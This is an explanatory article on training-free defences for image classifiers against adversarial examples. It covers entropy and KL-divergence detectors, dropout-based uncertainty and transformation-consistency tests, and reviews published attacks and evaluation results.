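# Training-free defences against adversarial inputs that use prediction entropy and KL divergence

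## What are these defences, and what does one need to know to follow them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the classifier labels it a cat. The best-known remedy is to retrain the classifier on such inputs. Another family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and checks the probabilities it outputs for signs of tampering.

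These defences use two signals. One is the entropy of a single prediction, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the possible classes. The other is how much the prediction changes when the defender blurs the input, flips it or adds noise. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two signals in a defence called TRIM.

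Defenders use both signals in the hope that an attacker who optimises for a wrong label will leave the rest of the output looking odd. The main dispute about these methods is whether the output still looks odd when the attacker also optimises for it to look normal.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier with K classes ends by computing K real numbers, one score per class, which the field calls logits. The class with the highest logit becomes the label, and the gap between the two highest logits is the margin. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

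pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, a margin of 3, softmax gives (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) at T = 1 and (0.736, 0.164, 0.100) at T = 2. At T = 0.5, the first class gets 0.997. Changing T can greatly change the apparent certainty but never changes the label, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order.

A softmax probability of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of being right, because it depends partly on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect which label is chosen. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits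 into large differences between probabilities. Any defence that sets a threshold on these probabilities has the same problem, and a threshold that suits one network may be useless on another.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that recur

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an input x correctly, an adversarial example is a valid input z that gets a different label and lies within distance epsilon of x, where epsilon is the perturbation budget.

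One must also choose how to measure distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance over the whole image, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. A very common budget of 8/255 in L-infinity lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes are enough, and it doesn't rely on unusual properties of neural networks. In the simplest case, a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If each value changes by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by epsilon × m × n. The possible change in the score therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel value stays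 fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an epsilon of 8/255 the score can rise by roughly 4,700 times the average weight magnitude.

The same paper uses this in an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. Because it takes a single step, it needs little compute and is fairly weak.

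Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of the same kind many times and clips the result back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. On this basis, they treat PGD as about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone.

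*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network choose the wrong class the attacker wants. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ), where Z stands for the logits and t for the wrong class. The second term stops falling once the logit for t is κ above the highest other logit. κ (kappa) is called the confidence parameter, and when it is 0, a tie is enough.

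AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack for adversaries who see only a model's output scores. The attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. It uses no gradients and stops at the first query that produces a wrong label.

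A defence that looks only at probabilities depends heavily on where the attack stops. C&W at kappa 0 and Square both tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where the top two classes are nearly tied. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), for example, a C&W variant with kappa at 0 fooled a detector that measured density but not one that measured confidence. With kappa at 10 on a two-class problem, the wrong class ends up with a probability of about 0.99995. FGSM can also produce very confident errors. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, with a large perturbation budget of 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

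The scale of the logits can also mislead whoever runs the attack. When softmax output is very close to 1, the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective against a published model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then divided the model's logits by a constant, which in effect changes the temperature but not the predicted labels, and the attack worked much better. The model had looked robust because of the scale of its logits. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions therefore uses a loss that ignores this scale.

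### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.11 nats, and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) has about 0.86. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. That maximum is 0.69 for two classes, 1.10 for three and 6.91 for a thousand, so entropy thresholds do not carry over between problems with different numbers of classes. Nor do they carry over between temperatures, because the logits 4, 1 and 0 from before give an entropy of 0.27 at T = 1, 0.75 at T = 2 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.

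Entropy describes one prediction. To compare two, these defences mostly use the KL divergence from p to q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit. Say a classifier outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an image and (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) after a slight blur. The KL divergence from the first to the second is about 0.80 nats, and from the second to the first it is about 1.08. The two differ because each direction weights the log ratios by its own starting distribution. In the second direction, the largest term comes from the middle class, whose probability rose from 0.08 to 0.65 after the blur. Anyone who reimplements one of these defences has to check which direction its threshold refers to.

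The KL divergence of a prediction p from the uniform distribution u over K classes is KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of p. A detector that measures this divergence is therefore an entropy detector with the sign reversed.

Several methods run the classifier on many altered copies of an input and average the predictions. One identity does much of the work there. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the individual predictions and m for their average. Then

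H(m) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖m)

The entropy of the averaged prediction m equals the average entropy of the individual predictions pᵢ plus their average KL divergence from m. Since m is the average of the pᵢ, H(m) is the average over i of −Σₖ pᵢₖ log mₖ. Adding and subtracting log pᵢₖ inside each sum splits it into H(pᵢ) and KL(pᵢ‖m).

For the blurred image, the average of the two predictions is (0.60, 0.365, 0.035), which has an entropy of 0.79. This equals the sum of the two predictions' average entropy, 0.58, and their average KL divergence from the averaged prediction, 0.21.

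The split is useful because a high-entropy average can arise in two ways. Suppose every copy of an image gets the prediction (0.5, 0.5). The average has an entropy of 0.69 and the KL term is zero, because the classifier is equally uncertain about every copy. Now suppose half the copies get (1, 0) and half get (0, 1). The average and its entropy are the same, but all 0.69 comes from the KL term, because each prediction is certain and the two halves contradict each other. An ambiguous photograph should look more like the first case, while an adversarial example that a small shift or blur undoes should look more like the second.

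### What "training-free" covers

Zhang and colleagues call their method training-free because it makes a standard pre-trained detector robust without further training. In other words, nobody trains or changes any weights for the defence. Somebody still has to set a threshold for how much entropy is too much, usually by looking at sample data. If that sample includes attacked inputs, the defence has in a loose sense learned from those attacks.

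Some defences are borderline cases of training-free methods. One group leaves the classifier unchanged but trains a companion network beside it. For example, in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attached a decoder to a digit classifier and trained the decoder to reconstruct the input, partly from the logits. The reconstructions of attacked images were visibly worse. Another group adjusts a few parameters at test time, for instance by running some gradient steps on the normalisation layers as each input arrives. These defences need no training phase before deployment, but the weights that produce the answer are no longer the original ones. On a strict reading, neither group is training-free. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* is even further from training-free, since it trains the classifier itself with a special loss so that a detector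 will work better on it.

The phrase "training-free" also has an unrelated use. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) applies it to systems that detect synthetic images by how well an autoencoder can reconstruct them, without a dedicated classifier. In that paper, the training-free system is the target of the attack.

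Adversarial training takes the opposite approach. Mądry and colleagues frame it as a min-max problem, in which the trainer chooses the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for each training example. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and trains on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried a version with FGSM, which needs less computation, and the error rate on FGSM-attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Against their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues got above 89% accuracy on digits and 46% on CIFAR-10. The second figure is low for a ten-class problem, but in 2020 Croce and Hein listed adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated.

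Adversarial training takes more computation, because every training step includes an attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks must be considerably larger. It can also fail, as Zhang and colleagues report for adversarially trained detectors of AI-generated images, whose accuracy ended up at around 50%, no better than guessing. A training-free defence avoids these problems and works on a model that someone else trained. However, the underlying classifier still gives the wrong answer on adversarial inputs, so the added check is the only protection.

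### How to tell whether a defence works

Some defences only detect suspicious inputs and flag or reject them. Others also correct them by returning a repaired label. With two classes, detecting a wrong label is enough to correct it, because if "real" is wrong then "fake" is right. With a thousand classes, knowing that the label is wrong leaves 999 candidates. If a detector wrongly flags a clean image, somebody has to look at it again, whereas a two-class corrector that makes the same mistake changes a right answer into a wrong one.

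Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked ones. Robust accuracy always depends on the attack. As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can only put an upper bound on robustness, and the bound means little if the attack is weak. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defence models on the leaderboard.

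Even AutoAttack is a fixed attack when run on the classifier alone, because it ignores any detector added afterwards. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence to target the whole system, so it must both produce a wrong label and pass the detector's check. The difference is large in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports bypassing ten detection methods. A result against fixed attacks shows that the signal exists, but it is little evidence that the defence is secure.

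Two further metrics apply to detectors. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags at a given threshold. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that attacked inputs look more normal to the detector than clean ones, which can happen when the detector treats high entropy as a sign of attack and the attack uses a high kappa.

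A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 adversarial inputs and 495 clean ones, so about five in six alarms are false. Rarity had a similar effect when Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to find a CIFAR-10 classifier's ordinary mistakes, which made up 5% of the test set. The AUROC was 93%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the rarity of errors into account, was 43%.

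### The work of 2016

That confidence experiment comes from one of two 2016 papers in which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced much of what later methods build on. In the baseline paper, they tested whether the largest softmax probability can reveal that a classifier is wrong, or that an input is unlike anything in the training data. The probabilities were poor as literal confidence estimates. On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. But right answers tended to score higher still, and a detector only needs the ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence from uniform, which is equivalent to the entropy score, and got results close to those from the maximum probability. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the maximum-probability method a baseline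 that is not trivial to beat. One successor, ODIN, adds temperature scaling and a preprocessing step to separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs further, as *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) describes.

The other paper, on early detection methods, applied the idea to deliberate attacks. Its best detector measured how large an image's components are along directions in pixel space where normal images vary little, and did not use the model's output. The softmax detector is in an appendix. Its rationale is that an attack that stops once the wrong class reaches about 50% probability leaves a much less confident prediction than clean images usually produce.

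Hendrycks and Gimpel then attacked their own detector. They constrained the attack on CIFAR-10 images to end with a KL divergence from uniform within one standard deviation of the clean average. It still succeeded 83% of the time, though the average L2 size of the change rose from 0.43 to 1.38. They concluded that evading the detector reduces image quality, but the evidence for this is limited. A tighter constraint of half a standard deviation gave a smaller average change of 1.08 (with 63% success), so stricter constraints did not consistently lead to larger changes. The experiment also set no fixed limit on the size of the change. Even with no constraint on the output, the largest pixel change averaged 0.081, over two and a half times the now-standard limit of 8/255, so the results don't show whether evasion is possible within that limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*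 (2019), a review, notes that attackers have since circumvented these early detectors.

The paper's closing pages also mention a preliminary experiment on a defence with no trained parts. The defence squares the pixel values of an attacked CIFAR-10 image, applies a slight Gaussian blur, takes the square root, and runs the classifier again. Often the image no longer fooled the classifier, so a defender could detect the attack by comparing the predictions before and after the blur.

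## What does the entropy of a single prediction reveal about an attack?

Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax detector flags unusually low confidence, which suits attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. Many attacks continue until the classifier gives the wrong label a higher probability than it usually gives a correct one, which makes the entropy unusually low. The entropy depends mostly on how far past the decision boundary the attack moves the input.

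### From margin to entropy

With two classes, the margin m between the logits fixes the entropy exactly. Softmax gives the winning class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the losing class q = 1/(1 + eᵐ). The negative logarithm of p is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and that of q is ln(1 + eᵐ), which equals m + ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Weighting each by its probability and using p + q = 1 gives

H = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + m / (1 + eᵐ)

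For a large margin, the first term is close to e⁻ᵐ and the second is close to m e⁻ᵐ, so H is about (m + 1)e⁻ᵐ. The approximation is off by less than 1% for margins of 5 or more.

| Margin m | Probability of the losing class | Entropy in nats | (m + 1)e⁻ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.365 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0402 | 0.0404 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
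| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Entropy barely changes near the boundary, where a margin of 0.5 still gives 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69. Further out, each extra unit of margin divides the entropy by nearly 2.7. Margins of 10, 20 and 40 would look the same on a linear axis, so plotting the logarithm of the entropy is better. In 32-bit arithmetic, the winning probability at a margin of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so code that subtracts it from 1 to get the losing probability returns an entropy of zero.

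With two classes, entropy always falls as the margin grows, so a threshold on entropy is equivalent to a threshold on the margin. With more classes, the margin no longer determines the entropy, and the two-class formula gives only a lower limit on it. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes has a margin of 5 and all 999 other logits are tied. The top class gets a probability of just 0.13, and the entropy is 6.40, close to the maximum of 6.91. With two classes, the same margin gives an entropy of 0.04.

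### Where the attack stops

Suppose a classifier labels a two-class image correctly with a margin of 5, which gives an entropy of 0.04. As an attack proceeds, the margin shrinks and the entropy rises, reaching 0.69 when the classes tie, after which the label flips. If the attack continues, the margin grows in favour of the wrong class and the entropy falls back along the same curve. At a wrong margin of 5, the entropy is again 0.04, so it cannot distinguish the attacked image from the original. At a wrong margin of 20, the entropy is about a millionth of its original value.

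PGD usually pushes an input well past the decision boundary, to a confident wrong prediction with low entropy. It maximises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. With two classes, if the wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's by m, the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ), which is close to m when m is large. The loss always increases with m, so the attack keeps increasing the margin until it runs out of steps or reaches the edge of its perturbation budget.

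The C&W attack has a target margin, kappa, so the margins in the table can be read as values of kappa. For two classes, a kappa of 0 should leave an entropy near 0.69, and a kappa of 10 should leave one near 0.0005. As kappa rises, the entropy of the attacked images falls from above the clean level to below it, and a detector that flags only high entropy drops to chance and then below. DeepFool, another gradient attack, searches for the smallest step across the nearest boundary. Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

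With more than two classes, a high loss doesn't guarantee low entropy. With ten classes, for example, an attack could take all the probability away from the right class and spread it evenly over the other nine, which would give an entropy of 2.20 nats out of a possible 2.30. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes low entropy as a side effect of attacking, because probabilities add up to 1. This argument works for any attack on two classes, and for attacks that drive one chosen wrong class towards a probability of 1. Experiments are needed to tell whether it also holds when the attacker accepts any of many wrong labels.

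### Low and high entropy in practice

In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) grouped images by prediction entropy and plotted the error rate of each group. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in a hundred classes. The error rate rises with entropy for clean images, but for images attacked with PGD it is high even where entropy is very low.

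The large number of attacked images with low-entropy predictions is more informative than their high error rate. In the main experiments by Ma and colleagues, PGD reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.00% accuracy, and when nearly every attacked image is misclassified, the error rate is high at any entropy. Above an entropy of about 0.6, the error rate of attacked images starts to climb with entropy, much as it does for clean ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to weaker attacks, which leave images that behave more like natural ones.

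Ma and colleagues also compared entropy with attack strength, measured by classification loss. The comparison covers C&W, DeepFool, FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, an attack that shifts pixels spatially, and AutoAttack, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They found a negative correlation between loss and entropy on all three datasets, which they call significant. Most of the attacks fall at the low-entropy end, while a few combine low loss with high entropy.

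That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point stands for an attack at one strength, which leaves only a few points per dataset. Also, once an attack has concentrated the probability in a single wrong class, a higher loss mathematically implies a lower entropy. The main finding is that attacks on classifiers with ten or a hundred classes tend to concentrate the probability this way. Ma and colleagues present the low-entropy pattern as new, but Smith and Gal had described and measured it seven years earlier.

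Ma and colleagues found that the entropy of C&W and DeepFool images differs much less from that of clean images than it does for other attacks, and on CIFAR-100 the two groups overlap. The overlap is probably because clean CIFAR-100 images are already hard to classify. An undefended ResNet-18 classified only 65.6% of them correctly, so a near-tie between two classes is not unusual even without an attack.

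Zhang and colleagues instead divide attacks by whether the attacker can see the model's gradients. They measured entropy on CNNSpot and UnivFD, two detectors of AI-generated images that classify each image as "real" or "fake". Entropy was low under two white-box attacks, which use the gradients (an iterated FGSM and one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD), and often high under two black-box attacks, which do not (Square and the pixel-rearranging Pixle). They suggest that gradients let an attacker confidently suppress the true class, while an attacker without them only pushes inputs towards the decision boundary.

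The pattern fits their four attacks, but access to gradients is probably not the cause. DeepFool and C&W at kappa 0 both use gradients and still produce inputs near the decision boundary. A black-box attacker can also continue after the first success if the model's scores are visible and the query budget allows it. This would take more queries and lower the entropy. A defender who expects high entropy from every black-box attack is therefore assuming that the attacker will stop soon after the first success.

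Results are mixed for attacks that use one pattern on many images. Ma and colleagues tested adversarial patches, visible patterns pasted over part of an image, and found no low-entropy signature even when the patch covered half the image. Their explanation is that a patch has to work on many different images, so it can't be tuned to any one of them. But in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that faint perturbations that also have to work on many images did lower entropy. They measured entropy differently, by applying softmax to the activations of hidden layers, and found a clear gap between clean and perturbed images in the deep layers but little difference in the shallow ones. The two results don't strictly conflict, but having to work on many images doesn't by itself explain why patches lack the signature.

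### One threshold or two

Suppose a two-class detector gives most clean images a margin between 3 and 9, which corresponds to entropies between about 0.19 and 0.0012. An attack that stops at the decision boundary produces an entropy near 0.69, and one that continues to a margin of 20 produces an entropy near 0.00000004. A rule that flags only entropies above 0.19 catches the first attack but accepts the second, because its low entropy resembles that of an exceptionally clear image. A rule that flags only entropies below 0.0012 catches the second attack and misses the first.

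A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit on entropy, and Zhang and colleagues flag any input that falls outside this band. The second limit adds false alarms. If each limit flags 2.5% of clean images, the false positive rate is 5%. The room below the band depends on the classifier. If it already gives clean images margins of 20, an attack needs a very large margin for its entropy to fall below the lower limit.

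AUROC can fail to show that entropy separates attacked images from clean ones. Suppose half the attacked images have higher entropy than every clean image and the other half have lower entropy than every clean image. A detector that flags any image outside the clean range would separate them perfectly. But a detector that uses entropy itself as the score has an AUROC of 0.5, because an attacked image scores higher than a clean one only half the time. A meaningful AUROC would require scoring each image by its distance from typical clean entropy, preferably on a logarithmic scale.

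Ma and colleagues' own defence has a version of this problem. Before correcting an image, it checks whether the image looks clean. An image passes if its entropy and its loss on an auxiliary task are both below set limits, with the entropy limit based on the average for clean images. An image with very low entropy therefore always passes the entropy half of the check, even though their paper identifies low entropy as the mark of an attack. The check was right 83% to 88% of the time across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but any low-entropy attack it caught must have failed on the auxiliary loss. Using that loss isn't training-free, because the classifier has to learn the auxiliary task during training.

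Even a two-sided rule misses attacks whose final entropy falls inside the band. Zhang and colleagues tested their rule against C&W at kappa 0 and PGD limited to 1/255, which keeps the attack from pushing an image far past the decision boundary. They used four detectors on two datasets and reversed the label of every image the rule flagged. Averaged over the two attacks, accuracy was 14% to 37% with the rule and 0.1% to 16% without a defence, while guessing would give 50%.

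The C&W results are odd because an image close to the decision boundary should have an entropy near the maximum of 0.69, but on CNNSpot with one of the datasets, the entropy band raised accuracy only from 0.9% to 4.0%. Either the images ended up further past the boundary than a kappa of 0 suggests, or the band's upper limit was too high for the defence to catch them.

### Several passes with dropout switched on

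One output can't show whether a network would give the same answer if its weights were slightly different. Dropout is an easy way to check. This training technique sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, mainly to limit overfitting, and engineers normally switch it off after training. If the defender leaves it on and runs the same image many times, each pass uses a different random part of the network, so the predictions vary.

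This has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and training with dropout approximates such a distribution. Each pass is then a random draw from it. If the draws disagree about an image, the training data did not determine how the network should treat similar images, as one might expect with an adversarial example. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, reported early support for this. A plain network was over-confident on attacked images, but in networks trained with dropout, the entropy of the prediction averaged over ten passes distinguished attacked images from clean ones. They added that much more research was necessary.

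In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) measured the variance of each class's probability across 50 passes and averaged it over the classes. They trained their networks with a dropout rate of 0.5. They ran two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. One stopped at the first wrong label, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised the variance above that of the original image in 83.4% of cases, and the second did so in only 4.0%.

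This is the best evidence that the stopping point matters, because the two versions are otherwise the same attack. The gap was smaller on MNIST, at 99.2% against 60.7%. C&W raised the variance for 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.5% of MNIST images. FGSM raised it for 74.7% and 92.2%, respectively.

Feinman and colleagues combined variance with a second score, which measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. For the long-running BIM on CIFAR-10, this density fell in 98.8% of cases, and the combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 although the variance had mostly dropped. On all attacks together, it reached 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The scores were combined by a small logistic regression trained on attacked images, so these figures are for a detector that had already seen the attacks.

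### Splitting the entropy

Smith and Gal use the identity for averaged predictions to separate images that are merely ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, from images unlike anything in the training data. In their terms:

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual passes. Mutual information is the KL term, which measures how much knowing the true label would reduce uncertainty about the weights. For example, two passes that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) average to (0.8, 0.2), which has an entropy of 0.500. Mutual information accounts for 0.032 of that.

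The split also helps explain why Feinman and colleagues got results from plain variance. The mutual information contains terms of the form p ln p. Replacing ln p with p − 1, the first term of its series around 1, reduces the mutual information to the sum of the class variances. In the example, that sum is 0.020, while the true mutual information is 0.032. The approximation is rough because p − 1 is close to ln p only when p is near 1, but the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

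Smith and Gal tested the idea by blending pairs of MNIST digits. They averaged either the pixels, which gives an unnatural overlay, or the compressed codes that an autoencoder assigns to the digits, which gives something closer to a plausible but ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the overlays, so it was the better score for distinguishing strange images from ambiguous ones.

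They then moved to photographs of cats and dogs, using a pre-trained ResNet with new dropout and final layers. They ran 20 passes and compared attacked images with a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives the AUROC at the smaller of their two perturbation budgets, treating higher scores as more suspicious. MIM is an iterative attack with momentum.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
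|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| MIM | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| FGSM | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

Entropy's AUROC of 0.048 for MIM is far below chance, so reversing the detector to treat low entropy as suspicious raises it to 0.952. The same reversal gives 0.929 for BIM. Both values are well above what mutual information achieves, although Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is useful here. However, the reversed detector would fail on attacks that stop at the decision boundary. The low original AUROCs also depend on the clean images, many of which were ambiguous to this network.

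Detection of FGSM examples was close to chance on every score. Smith and Gal suspect this is partly because the attack changed the label only about half the time.

Mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, because it equals that entropy minus the expected entropy, which is never negative. If an attack drives the entropy of the averaged prediction down to 0.0005, the mutual information can be at most 0.0005. An attacker who makes every pass predict the same wrong class with high confidence therefore removes both signals of uncertainty, which is consistent with the 4.0% that Feinman and colleagues got for the long-running BIM.

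### Networks trained without dropout

These scores require a network trained with dropout. Without randomness, every pass gives the same prediction and the mutual information is zero. Dropout can be added to a finished network, but its later layers were not trained to handle missing units, and the Bayesian interpretation no longer applies. Smith and Gal had to replace and retrain the end of their ResNet. The method is therefore training-free only if the classifier was already trained with dropout. Where dropout affects only the last layers, as in their network, the extra passes take little computation because the defender can compute the earlier layers once and reuse the result.

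Training with dropout doesn't make the uncertainty reliable either. Smith and Gal mapped a digit classifier's uncertainty over a two-dimensional space of generated images and found "holes", regions where the network confidently labelled nonsense, including a meaningless shape it classified as a 2. They attribute this to dropout sampling only weights close to a single solution. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes.

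They also write that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their results for cats and dogs don't support this. BIM changed the label in 90.0% of cases with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. On this task, averaging the passes also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images, possibly because the dropout rate was high. A defender with a trained network without dropout can still get several predictions to compare by altering the image.

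## What does the change in a prediction under a small transformation reveal?

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a horizontal flip, a slight zoom or a light blur, so a classifier that recognises the dog should give nearly the same prediction for both versions. With an adversarial example, the two predictions often differ, because the attacker tuned each pixel change to one exact arrangement of the image. A flip moves those changes, and they may no longer produce the wrong label.

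The linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of an attack's effect a flip can undo. The attack moves a score by epsilon × m × n, because every pixel change agrees in sign with its weight. If the flip pairs each change with an unrelated weight, the signs agree only about half the time and most of the contributions cancel, so the typical shift is about epsilon × m × √n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388, so the attack would lose nearly all its effect. In practice it loses less, because real networks are not linear and a light blur leaves much of the perturbation in place.

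### Two passes and one threshold

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, started with ordinary mistakes. They chose alterations that could occur naturally in photography: a flip, a 3-pixel horizontal blur, conversion to greyscale, higher contrast and a change in the brightness curve known as gamma correction. A year later, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, applied the idea to attacks. Their detector has four steps:

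1. Run the classifier on the image x and keep the probabilities F(x).
2. Transform the image, for instance by flipping it, and run the classifier again to get F(t(x)).
3. Compute KL(F(x)‖F(t(x))).
4. Reject the image if the result exceeds a threshold τ.

The defender can set τ using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them score above it. The method needs no access to the weights and takes two passes through the network, compared with 50 for Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. Roth and colleagues and Hu and colleagues built related tests that use random noise, and Zhang and colleagues include a KL test in TRIM.

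### What KL divergence measures when the change is small

Suppose the transformation adds δₖ to the logit of class k, which turns the prediction p into q. Softmax gives qₖ = pₖ exp(δₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact formula:

KL(p‖q) = log Σₖ pₖ exp(δₖ) − Σₖ pₖ δₖ

For small shifts, one can expand the first term to second order. It becomes the average shift plus half the variance of the shifts, and the average cancels against the last term:

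KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σₖ pₖ (δₖ − δ̄)², where δ̄ = Σₖ pₖ δₖ

KL divergence is therefore about half the variance of the logit shifts δ, with each class weighted by its probability. In matrix form, this is ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information of the prediction with respect to the logits, which measures how much a small shift in the logits changes the probabilities. If the pixels change by a small η, then δ is about Jη, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. The KL divergence is then about ½ ηᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jη.

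With two classes, the formula reduces to ½ p(1 − p)(Δm)², where Δm is the change in the margin. The table compares this value with the exact KL divergence for a small change and for a change that reverses the label.

| Margin before | KL if the margin falls by 0.5 | Approximation | KL if the margin falls to −3 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 2.33 | 1.31 |
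| 5 | 0.00099 | 0.00083 | 2.99 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.0000068 | 0.0000057 | 3.05 | 0.0038 |

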